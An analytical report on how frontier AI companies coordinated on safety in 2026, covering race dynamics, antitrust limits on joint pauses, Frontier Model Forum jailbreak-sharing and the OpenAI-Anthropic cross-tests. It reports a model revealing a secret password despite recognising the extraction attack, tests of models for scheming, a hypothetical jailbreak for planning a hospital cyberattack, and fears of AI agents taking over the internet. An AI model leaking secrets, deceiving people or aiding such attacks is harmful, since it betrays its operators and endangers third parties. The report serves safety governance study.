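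Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy removed its original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted by PC Gamer). GovAI identifies the main justification as a collective action problem, since the risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could become less safe. According to Semafor, an executive said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

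The race model supports part of this argument. If one of the two teams that had settled at a safety of 0.5 returns to complete safety and the other does not react, the careful team wins only one race in eight. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to 44%, which is a small improvement for a large sacrifice, but still an improvement. The conclusion that the world becomes less safe depends on the further assumption that a leading company does some good it could not do from behind, such as influencing regulation or its rivals.

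If the careful team can bind itself in advance and its rival believes it, the rival no longer has to take such large risks to win. Armstrong and colleagues do not work through this case, but their assumptions imply that the rival's best choice is a safety of about 0.82, which lowers the chance of disaster to about 12%. The careful team's expected payoff also rises to 0.33, from 0.25 at a safety of 0.5.

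A third company would weaken the effect, because the two that had made no promise would still be racing each other. The promise also has to be believable, which is hard when a company can rewrite its own policy. Anthropic's pledge might have influenced its rivals more if Anthropic had not been free to drop it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Nine months after removing the pledge, Anthropic slowed down anyway, delaying pretraining by at least six weeks. According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes, the main reasons were to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and no incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

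*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a much lower estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's modelling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate.

Both numbers can be right, because the six-week wait applies to one training run while Anthropic's other research continues. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. The shorter wait could have a larger effect because it would apply repeatedly while AI was speeding up its own development.

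The estimate comes from a simulation by a group that wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. It also doesn't measure the effect of the delay on security, which Anthropic said was the delay's main purpose. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft of the model's weights even if the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only two days.

The delay shows that companies still have some freedom to be careful when they compete. But Anthropic's rivals had no promise to rely on when they made their plans.

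### The "race to the top"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that competition can push companies towards less safety, but he thinks it can also push them towards more. He calls this the "Race to the Top". A company develops a good safety practice and publishes it, and others can then adopt it. Talented people prefer to work for the safer company, so its competitors copy the practice to avoid losing recruits. Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

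In the example of the two tests, suppose a company that contributes alone attracts recruits and customers worth 2 from the company that holds back. Contributing alone then yields 1 instead of −1, and holding back while a rival contributes yields 1 instead of 3. Each company now does better by contributing, whatever the other does. The loss of recruits and customers penalizes holding back, so no government penalty is needed.

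Amodei's evidence comes mostly from hiring. He says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that once a few have done this, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail".

This is first-hand testimony from someone who has seen a lot of hiring, but he also has an interest in the conclusion. He doesn't name a company that changed, or say what it changed and when. Safety frameworks are perhaps the best example to test. Anthropic's first took effect in September 2023, and many competitors later published their own. But governments had asked for them at Seoul, so it is hard to know how much recruits influenced the decision. Judging by SaferAI's scores, competitors also copied the frameworks only superficially.

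The mechanism also depends on whether people can recognise a safer company. Askell and colleagues argue that customers generally can't tell how safe a complex AI system is. Recruits may know more, but they can't see most of a company's internal work until they join. If recruits and customers reward a reputation for safety, a company can profit from that reputation without doing all of the safety work.

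The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, accused Anthropic of something very close to this. It organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and racing to build AI that improves itself. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center cited the pause commitments dropped in February as an example. By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

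The signatories include both AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible, so the distrust is not limited to one group. But the number of signatories is weak evidence that the accusation is true. Anthropic did drop its pause commitments, but hardly "quietly", as the statement claims, since it announced the new policy and explained its reasoning. The statement also does little to rebut Amodei's main claim that the industry as a whole is safer than it would be without Anthropic. That could be true even if Anthropic itself is not safe.

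That claim is hard to test, and Amodei acknowledges that while the race to the top works better if Anthropic is in the lead, being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic's rivals copy its safety practices but also work faster to catch up with its models, the overall effect could be good or bad.

Nate Soares, one of the signatories, raises a different objection in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you think you can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who does so must do everything in their power to change the situation that seems to make it necessary. Amodei's essay proposes laws that would bind every frontier developer, which could work much like the penalty of 2, but the Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic has lobbied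 to weaken safety bills.

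## What competition law lets AI companies agree on

In the race model, a careful team gains if its rival believes its promise to be careful. Rivals could go further and promise each other that they will all be careful, but in the United States that could be illegal. Agreements between competitors are suspect under antitrust law, the American term for competition law, because companies that agree to compete less usually do so at their customers' expense.

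### Agreements that break the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge agreements between competitors in one of two ways, as Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, or in themselves, whatever the companies' reasons. These include price fixing and output restrictions, in which competitors agree to produce or sell less.

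If AI companies agreed to test a new technology together, a court would judge the agreement under the rule of reason, weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. If they agreed to limit their output, a court would probably condemn the agreement without hearing evidence on whether the limit benefited the public.

Section 1 covers only agreements. Felstead notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that a developer that pauses on its own is unlikely to violate Section 1. Courts have also refused to find a violation when companies merely watch each other and adjust. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 therefore carry little legal risk if each company made its own decision.

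The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the law, but states and private plaintiffs can also sue, and private plaintiffs who win can receive three times their loss. Suppose a court found that an illegal slowdown had made a $20 monthly subscription worth 10% less for six months. Each subscriber would have lost $12 and could recover $36. With ten million subscribers, the total would be $360 million.

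### Safety as a defence

The main obstacle to defending an agreement on the grounds that it made people safer is a 1978 Supreme Court ruling, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics banned competitive bidding, so clients couldn't choose an engineer by comparing prices. The society argued that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for customers, and a profession could not defend its ban by arguing otherwise.

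This is awkward for AI companies, because the race model rests on much the same reasoning as the engineers' argument that competition leads everyone to take too little care. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who buy nothing from them. But a bridge collapse also kills people who never hired the engineer, so the two cases differ mostly in scale.

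Safety benefits can still weigh in an agreement's favor under the rule of reason. Customers want a model that doesn't leak their data, so a joint test that helps companies build one improves the product. Benefits to people outside the market, such as the patients of a hospital that attackers would otherwise have shut down, are much harder to count, so antitrust law can leave out the same externalities that the companies do.

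### Four kinds of agreement, by legal risk

Suppose two developers each find that their newest model could help an attacker shut down a hospital's network. The table lists four things they could agree to do about it, ordered from least to most legal risk. The order is partly judgement, because courts have little experience with AI safety agreements.

| Agreement | What the companies would do | Likely treatment | What would raise the risk |
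|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Tell each other which accounts and methods attackers use | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Passing on prices or planned release dates |
| Common tests | Design one hospital-attack test and run it on both models | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Learning a rival's plans from its unreleased model |
| Common release standard | Agree not to release a model that fails the test | Uncertain | A binding promise, or a standard that shuts out smaller rivals |
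| Joint limit on pace | Agree not to train a more capable model for six months | Possibly illegal per se | Firm commitments with penalties for cheating |

Sharing threat information has the clearest precedent. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that this exemption already covers some AI safety research, but would prefer an explicit one. A stopgap keeps the existing exemption in force only until 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

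Companies can use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act for common tests. It guarantees that courts will judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the authorities can limit any damages to the actual loss. The guarantee requires a contract, though, and doesn't cover agreements that restrict the sale of a product.

A common release standard is the hardest kind of agreement to classify. If companies write a standard together and each decides whether to follow it, this looks like ordinary standard-setting, which courts usually assess under the rule of reason. But if they promise each other to withhold any model that fails the standard, they have agreed to keep products off the market.

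A joint limit on pace is the riskiest, but its design matters. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause similar work. Felstead compares four versions of it:

- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. The risk is low, because there is no agreement.
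- The companies sign a contract to pause together. A court could find this illegal per se.
- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to stop when one model fails. This is easier to defend, but one company's failure still holds up another's product.
- A law orders the pause. Obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

Felstead also points out that the features that make a pause work create legal risk. Companies need firm commitments, a way to check them and consequences for cheating, and all of these help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

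European competition law also allows some joint research. In a 2023 regulation that Felstead quotes, the European Commission wrote that research cooperation is most likely to bring progress if the partners contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities". That description fits shared tests much better than a joint pause. The EU's AI Act makes some agreements unnecessary because it requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate those models and reduce their risks, whatever their rivals do.

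### The dispute in 2026

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that would partly settle what competition law lets AI companies agree on. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about certain AI risks and help each other deal with them. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI to reduce those risks.

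The bill lists six risks:

- theft or misuse of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- AI that people can no longer properly oversee or shut down
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the dangers above
- models that are open to dangerous break-ins

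The conditions are strict. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that reducing a listed risk was its exclusive purpose, with at most an "insubstantial part" of the action serving any other purpose. That could be hard to show if a delay also saved the company a lot of money on computing. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before a joint delay, but they wouldn't need its approval. The government could still ask a court to stop them if the delay was likely to increase the listed risks overall, perhaps because a less careful developer would catch up.

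The Justice Department would have to keep these notices secret. Secrecy would protect details an attacker could use, but subscribers might never learn that the companies had agreed to slow down, or why.

In a statement published by Senator Banks's office (2026), Google supported the bill and welcomed clear rules for sharing threat intelligence and working on standards and benchmarks. Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, but it was uncertain whether the final law would include it. DiMolfetta reported that in early November industry groups were still asking Congress to use the defence bill to renew the 2015 cybersecurity law. Companies therefore had no exemption to rely on that autumn, when they were seriously discussing a slowdown.

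People at leading AI companies had begun to discuss a slowdown in public in July. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of these companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

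In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a three-step plan. Amodei considered it urgent because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not want to halt training. The steps differ a good deal in legal risk.

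1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work. Anthropic committed to this on its own, so it needed no agreement with a rival.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". This is the step that could break section 1. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".
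3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Governments would make these agreements, so the main difficulties are diplomacy and verification.

According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, but Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Altman's statement does not imply that the law already allows everything Amodei proposed. Without a waiver, OpenAI can slow down alone and can probably work with rivals on common tests, but it could not safely sign a joint limit on pace.

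Both remarks soon appeared in a lawsuit. On 18 September, four paying users filed a proposed class action in northern California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* claim that the companies illegally agreed to coordinate a slowdown, and that this made the users' subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

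The plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, which may not be enough to prove an agreement. Executives who all say that AI should slow down could have reached that view separately, and Amodei's remark about a waiver suggests he thought the companies still lacked permission to agree. But the plaintiffs could argue that the executives were making each other offers in public. No ruling had been reported by early December. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a concrete reason to discourage conversations between companies about slowing down.

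The White House Accord, which came eleven days after the suit, would not by itself protect companies from competition law if they agreed to slow down together. Companies are shielded from liability when they obey a legal requirement, but the Accord is voluntary.

### Exemption, guidance or neither

In Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane argue for a narrow exemption. They had drafted an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which then advised the sponsors of the Schiff-Banks bill, so they are hardly neutral. They say researchers sometimes find a danger that also affects other companies' models and have to act quickly. Antitrust questions depend so heavily on the facts that a company's lawyers can't just tell researchers to call their counterparts. Official advice on a proposed collaboration often takes months.

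Their main example is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese companies have done this to American models on a large scale. Each American company sees only some of the suspicious accounts, so the companies would need to combine their evidence to see the whole campaign. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had made its members cautious about even discussing ways to spot distillation, and that they had not yet talked about stopping it.

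Sharing evidence might not be enough to stop distillers. A company can limit a new model to trusted customers for a while, but if a rival sells a similar model to everyone, a distiller can copy the rival's model instead. The companies would have to limit access together, which could be illegal per se.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, although many would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies. Some thought that courts could already tell real safety cooperation from a cartel. One preferred guidance because the technology is moving fast and agencies can change or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can change a law. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The Chamber, a business lobby, quotes only a handful of replies,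 so the "most" it reports may be quite a small group.

In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their general guidance on cooperation between competitors. ProMarket reports that in February 2026 they opened an inquiry into a replacement. The old guidance presumed a collaboration lawful if the companies together had no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could compete with theirs. Felstead doubts that frontier developers would benefit from either rule if it were restored.

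Schnabel and Crane's best argument against relying on guidance is that it does not bind private plaintiffs or states. The Buist suit, which four consumers brought, supports this argument. But Schnabel and Crane's proposed exemption wouldn't necessarily have kept the companies out of court either. A company would have to prove that the exemption applied, and could use it for a joint delay only if it had notified the Justice Department beforehand.

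Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, oppose an exemption. They call the companies' request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington shows "real leadership". Their suspicion is well founded, because the company with the best model gains from a pause that stops its rivals from catching up, and every company saves money if it can train new models less often without losing customers. An exemption would also weaken one of the few ways customers can challenge such a deal. One of the Chamber's experts thought the major developers had already shown that their incentives don't favour safety, and wanted the government to set rules in advance instead.

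Guidance is probably enough to let companies share threat information and agree on common tests, where the legal risk is low and the main obstacle is their lawyers' caution. It is too weak to protect a joint limit on the pace of AI development, because a private plaintiff could still sue and a court might find the agreement illegal per se. If such a limit is a good idea, Congress would have to permit or require it. A requirement would also bind developers that refused to join.

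### How much the law explains

Antitrust law explains fairly well why AI companies have not jointly limited how fast they develop AI. It also seems to have discouraged some cooperation that is probably legal, if Meserole's account of the distillation talks is right.

Competition law explains much less of the variation in company practices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't prevent a developer from copying a rival's published safety framework, appointing an internal auditor or publishing its test results. A typical company could triple its SaferAI score by copying its competitors' practices, without speaking to them.

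The evidence that antitrust law is the main obstacle also comes largely from parties with a stake in the answer, such as the companies and the exemption's supporters. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the harm lies mostly in collaborations "that never occur". That may be true, but such collaborations leave little evidence of whether antitrust concerns or rivalry prevented them. Schnabel and Crane themselves accept that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may play a part.

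Companies could also do more under existing law. They can ask the Justice Department to review a proposed collaboration before it begins. The review can take several months, which is a serious problem when somebody is already stealing a model's abilities, but a poor reason not to develop common tests over several years. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 without any new antitrust exemption.

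An exemption would remove a legal risk of cooperating, but companies would still benefit from holding back. In the earlier example of two safety tests, each company would still do better by leaving the work to its rival. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said in a statement from Senator Schiff's office (2026) that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" once they could coordinate without legal risk. If they still shared little, that would be strong evidence that antitrust law had not been the main obstacle.

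## How AI companies share findings and test each other's models

AI companies already share some safety findings without an antitrust exemption. They publish research, brief government officials, and warn each other through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models. All of this is voluntary, and no published rule requires a company to act on a warning it receives.

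### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a company that wants to join must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record of safety, and intends to contribute. Each of the six companies has one employee on the board, and most of these employees work on policy or public affairs.

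The Forum's revenue was $3 million in its 2025 financial year, which is very little for a group that includes Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. That figure somewhat understates the members' contribution, because their security experts also help write the Forum's guidance. The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a separate $12 million initiative that pays for outside research. One of the fund's grantees built a 322-question test of how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research.

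The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* include five technical reports from April 2025 to February 2026, on thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, cyber risks and testing for dangerous capabilities. Members can ignore this guidance. In May 2025 the Forum described an emerging industry consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for more tests or stronger safeguards. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI still defined their thresholds for biological weapons quite differently.

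### The 2025 agreement

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* names three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting past a model's safeguards
- threats, such as signs that somebody is trying to break into a model or tamper with it
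- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they learn from shared information only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing a model, improving its defences and generating training data to fix a known safety gap.

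Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols by February 2026, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. In May the Forum said the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it didn't describe any.

The Forum has not published the agreement. It also has not announced how many findings each member has shared, how long the warnings took to arrive, or how many problems the recipients fixed. Outsiders can't tell whether the six companies warn each other every day or a few times a year under the agreement, or whether a member that stays silent or misuses a rival's information would face any consequence.

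### One finding, five channels

Suppose a researcher at a frontier developer finds a jailbreak that makes the company's newest model plan a working attack on a hospital's network, and suspects that it also works on rival models. The table shows what would happen to this finding in four existing channels and one that researchers have proposed.

| Channel | Who learns of the finding | When | Does the channel oblige anyone to act? |
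|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Everybody, including attackers | When the company chooses | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Other members, in confidence | When the company chooses | Not under any published rule |
| Private briefing of the US government | Officials, but not necessarily rivals | When the company chooses | No |
| Mutual test | The rival whose model fails, then the public | In 2025, after the models' release | No |
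| Coordinated pausing (proposed) | The other developers in the scheme | When a model fails a set of tests | Yes, they all pause related work |

The proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), is the only one of the five in which a warning creates a duty. The previous section covers its legal problems.

In the Forum, the researcher's company first decides whether to share the jailbreak. If it does, a rival can try the jailbreak on its own models, train them to resist it and watch for customers who use it. The rival may instead decide that other problems are more urgent.

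That decision can be reasonable, because many jailbreaks do little harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a method for rating them that the Forum released in autumn 2026. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of capabilities it covers, how easily attackers could use it and how easily they could discover it. The hospital jailbreak would presumably score high for the capability it unlocks, and higher overall if anyone could copy it from a web page.

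A shared scale would help companies that now use words like "high" to mean different things. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026. The method rates the problem, and each company decides how to respond.

Companies brief the government separately. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that many frontier developers have their own voluntary channels with the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Meserole also asked for clearer rules on when the government might have to disclose what companies tell it in confidence (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

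Companies also worry that warning each other about a problem could be treated as a legal admission. The Forum argues that sharing a finding with other companies shouldn't by itself trigger a duty to report it to a regulator, because companies would then share less. They probably would share less about minor problems and near misses. But the Forum's position is also convenient for its members, who could tell competitors about a problem without telling anyone who has power over them.

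### The tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the models and would have interfered with the tests.

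OpenAI's tests covered four areas:

- Following the right instructions. A model should obey its standing instructions when a user tries to override them. In one test, the instructions contained a secret password and the user tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 scored perfectly. On another prompt, Opus 4 recognised the attack, explained that it wouldn't answer, and revealed the password anyway.
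- Resisting jailbreaks. The Claude models generally did worse than o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's two reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In one scenario the gap between Claude and o3 disappeared after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automated grader.
- Avoiding invented facts. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made up more answers.
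- Scheming, or deceiving people in pursuit of a goal. Sonnet 4 and o3 did best. Opus 4 did worse with its reasoning switched on than with it off.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that OpenAI's reasoning models held up well in Anthropic's tests, but GPT-4.1, a general chat model, was more open to misuse. Anthropic also tested situations that OpenAI had not made a priority, such as whistleblowing. A rival's testers are useful partly because they haven't spent years looking for the same problems as the developer.

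The results are a poor basis for ranking the two companies. Each knew its own models much better than its rival's. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that people had developed by attacking OpenAI's models. Claude scored well, but those prompts were a weak test for weaknesses that only Claude has. The tests also used deliberately difficult situations, so they don't measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

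The tests also came too late to prevent a bad release. Customers were already using all the models tested, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out. Testing unreleased models would be more useful for safety, but it would show each company what its rival was about to sell.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a second round of tests on the other's models. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* quotes Anthropic as saying at the time of the first round that it expected closely coordinated tests to be "a small part of our safety evaluation portfolio". OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and thought that more standardised tools would make them easier to repeat, so the effort involved doesn't fully explain the apparent lack of a second round.

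Rivalry may be part of the explanation. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools the same month the results appeared because OpenAI had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms of service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. A company needs access to test a competitor's models, and the competitor can withdraw it. Nuclear operators, by contrast, routinely review each other's plants.

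### The talks of September 2026

A standing organisation could make such tests routine. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called on the United States to create one that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of its funding, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

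On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been talking with Anthropic and Google DeepMind about safety for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). So the talks began before Amodei called for coordination on 12 September.

The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, and that by 24 September the companies were planning to go ahead without the government. They hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

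Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Unlike FINRA, it would not answer to a government agency.

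Under such standards, a developer might have to report the hospital jailbreak. But nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers, so it is unclear what would happen to a developer that did not report it. Most of the details in the reports come from unnamed people familiar with the talks, and the three companies do not appear to have published any draft standards.

Their discussions continued alongside wider calls for common rules. Stan notes that on 22 September the EU and 21 countries asked for international oversight of frontier AI. The next day, Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards. The White House Accord followed on 29 September but did not create the proposed authority.

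The head of Cohere, which was not part of the talks, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere has an interest in saying so, and its own safety framework received the lowest of SaferAI's twelve scores. Its concern about who writes the rules is still reasonable, because three large companies could set testing requirements that a smaller rival can't afford, even without intending to exclude anyone.

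### What stays secret, and why

Companies have several reasons for keeping findings private, and some are better than others.

Safety findings can help attackers. A collection of working jailbreaks is as useful to a criminal as it is to a security team. Details of how a company protects its model weights could show a thief which defences to avoid.

A finding can also be worth money. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Competitors who saw test results for an unreleased model would learn how capable it is and perhaps when it will go on sale. The Forum's restrictions on use are meant to deal with this, but an engineer who has learned how a rival fixed a problem can't easily avoid using that knowledge when working on a product.

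Finally, companies fear penalties and lawsuits. The Forum says sharing quickly loses its value if members expect it to expose them to regulators, competitors or legal claims.

Outsiders can't easily tell these reasons apart. A company could describe an embarrassing test result as too dangerous to publish, and nobody without access to the result could contradict the claim.

The Forum has proposed sorting the results of biological risk tests into three tiers: public, shared only with trusted experts, and kept inside the company. This makes sense as long as companies don't keep all the results internal.

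### Publishing or sharing in private

Publishing findings informs people whom private channels leave out, including small developers, academics and customers. It also lets others check the work. Readers know that OpenAI's automated grader made mistakes because OpenAI published a detailed report. If the two companies had exchanged their results only in private, customers would have had no way to learn that GPT-4.1 was easier to misuse.

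Sharing a finding privately is better when it is dangerous and nobody has fixed the problem yet. If the researcher published the hospital jailbreak, attackers could use it the next day against every model that shared the weakness. Companies may also be more candid with five competitors who have similar problems than with the public.

Secrecy can be temporary, which reduces the conflict between these arguments. Researchers who find a security flaw in software commonly tell its maker first and publish the details once the maker has had time to fix it. AI companies could do the same with most jailbreaks. Instructions for making a pathogen are different, because they remain dangerous even after companies fix their models.

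Even if a finding has to stay secret permanently, that doesn't justify hiding how well the channel works. The Forum could publish how many warnings its members sent last year, how many led to a fix, and how long the fixes took. Outsiders could use those figures to judge whether the agreement works, and attackers would learn almost nothing from them. At present, outsiders have to rely on the Forum's statement that the results are promising.

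### Who is left out

Of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in 2026, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta belong to the Forum. The other five (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) received the five lowest grades, so the developers that could probably learn most from shared warnings don't get them. The Forum's requirement of a good safety record helps keep them out, but members would share less if they had to disclose their weaknesses to a company they considered careless. In February 2026 the Forum said it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and it was still working on this in May.

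All six members are American. Sharing with Chinese developers would be especially difficult because American companies accuse some of them of copying American models. Meserole also wants guidance on what export control law allows companies to share. But an attacker who can't use the hospital jailbreak on an American model may be able to use it on a Chinese model whose developer wasn't warned.

Warnings also do less good when a model's weights are public, because the developer can't repair copies already downloaded. A hospital at risk of attack then needs the warning more than the developer does. Meserole notes that small, poorly funded operators in healthcare, water and energy are particularly exposed to AI-assisted attacks. These operators have their own threat-sharing groups, so the Forum would have to get a finding to those groups in time for it to be useful.

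Even members face no published penalty for withholding a finding. Sending a warning requires much less of a company than the shared safety tests in the earlier example, so companies may well send one in the hope of getting others in return. That incentive is weakest when a finding would embarrass the company that made it or reveal the abilities of an unreleased model. Rivals wouldn't know that the company had withheld such a finding. To find out, someone would have to compare its internal records with what it had shared, and the Forum has not announced any arrangement for doing so.

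## Arguments for and against making companies primarily responsible

Often only the company that made a safety finding knows whether it has withheld the finding. This is a reason to give companies the first duty to prevent harm, since nobody else can act on what only they know, but also a reason not to let them judge their own performance. People arguing about "primary" responsibility often mix these two claims with the separate claims that companies should be the first to pay for harm and the first to be blamed for it.

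### Control, knowledge and speed

A duty to prevent harm is useful only if it falls on someone who can prevent it. A frontier developer decides how to train its model, which safeguards to add and whether to release it. The people at risk usually make none of these decisions, so the first duty should fall on the developer. A draft state law from the Future of Life Institute (2026) applies similar reasoning to liability. It would treat developers as the manufacturers of their models and refers to the ability to test a model and make it safe.

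Developers lose some of this control once a model is in use. An attacker can ask for a harmful program in small, innocent-looking pieces, and users can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. But the developer chose to release the model in that form, and it has more reason to be careful before giving up control permanently.

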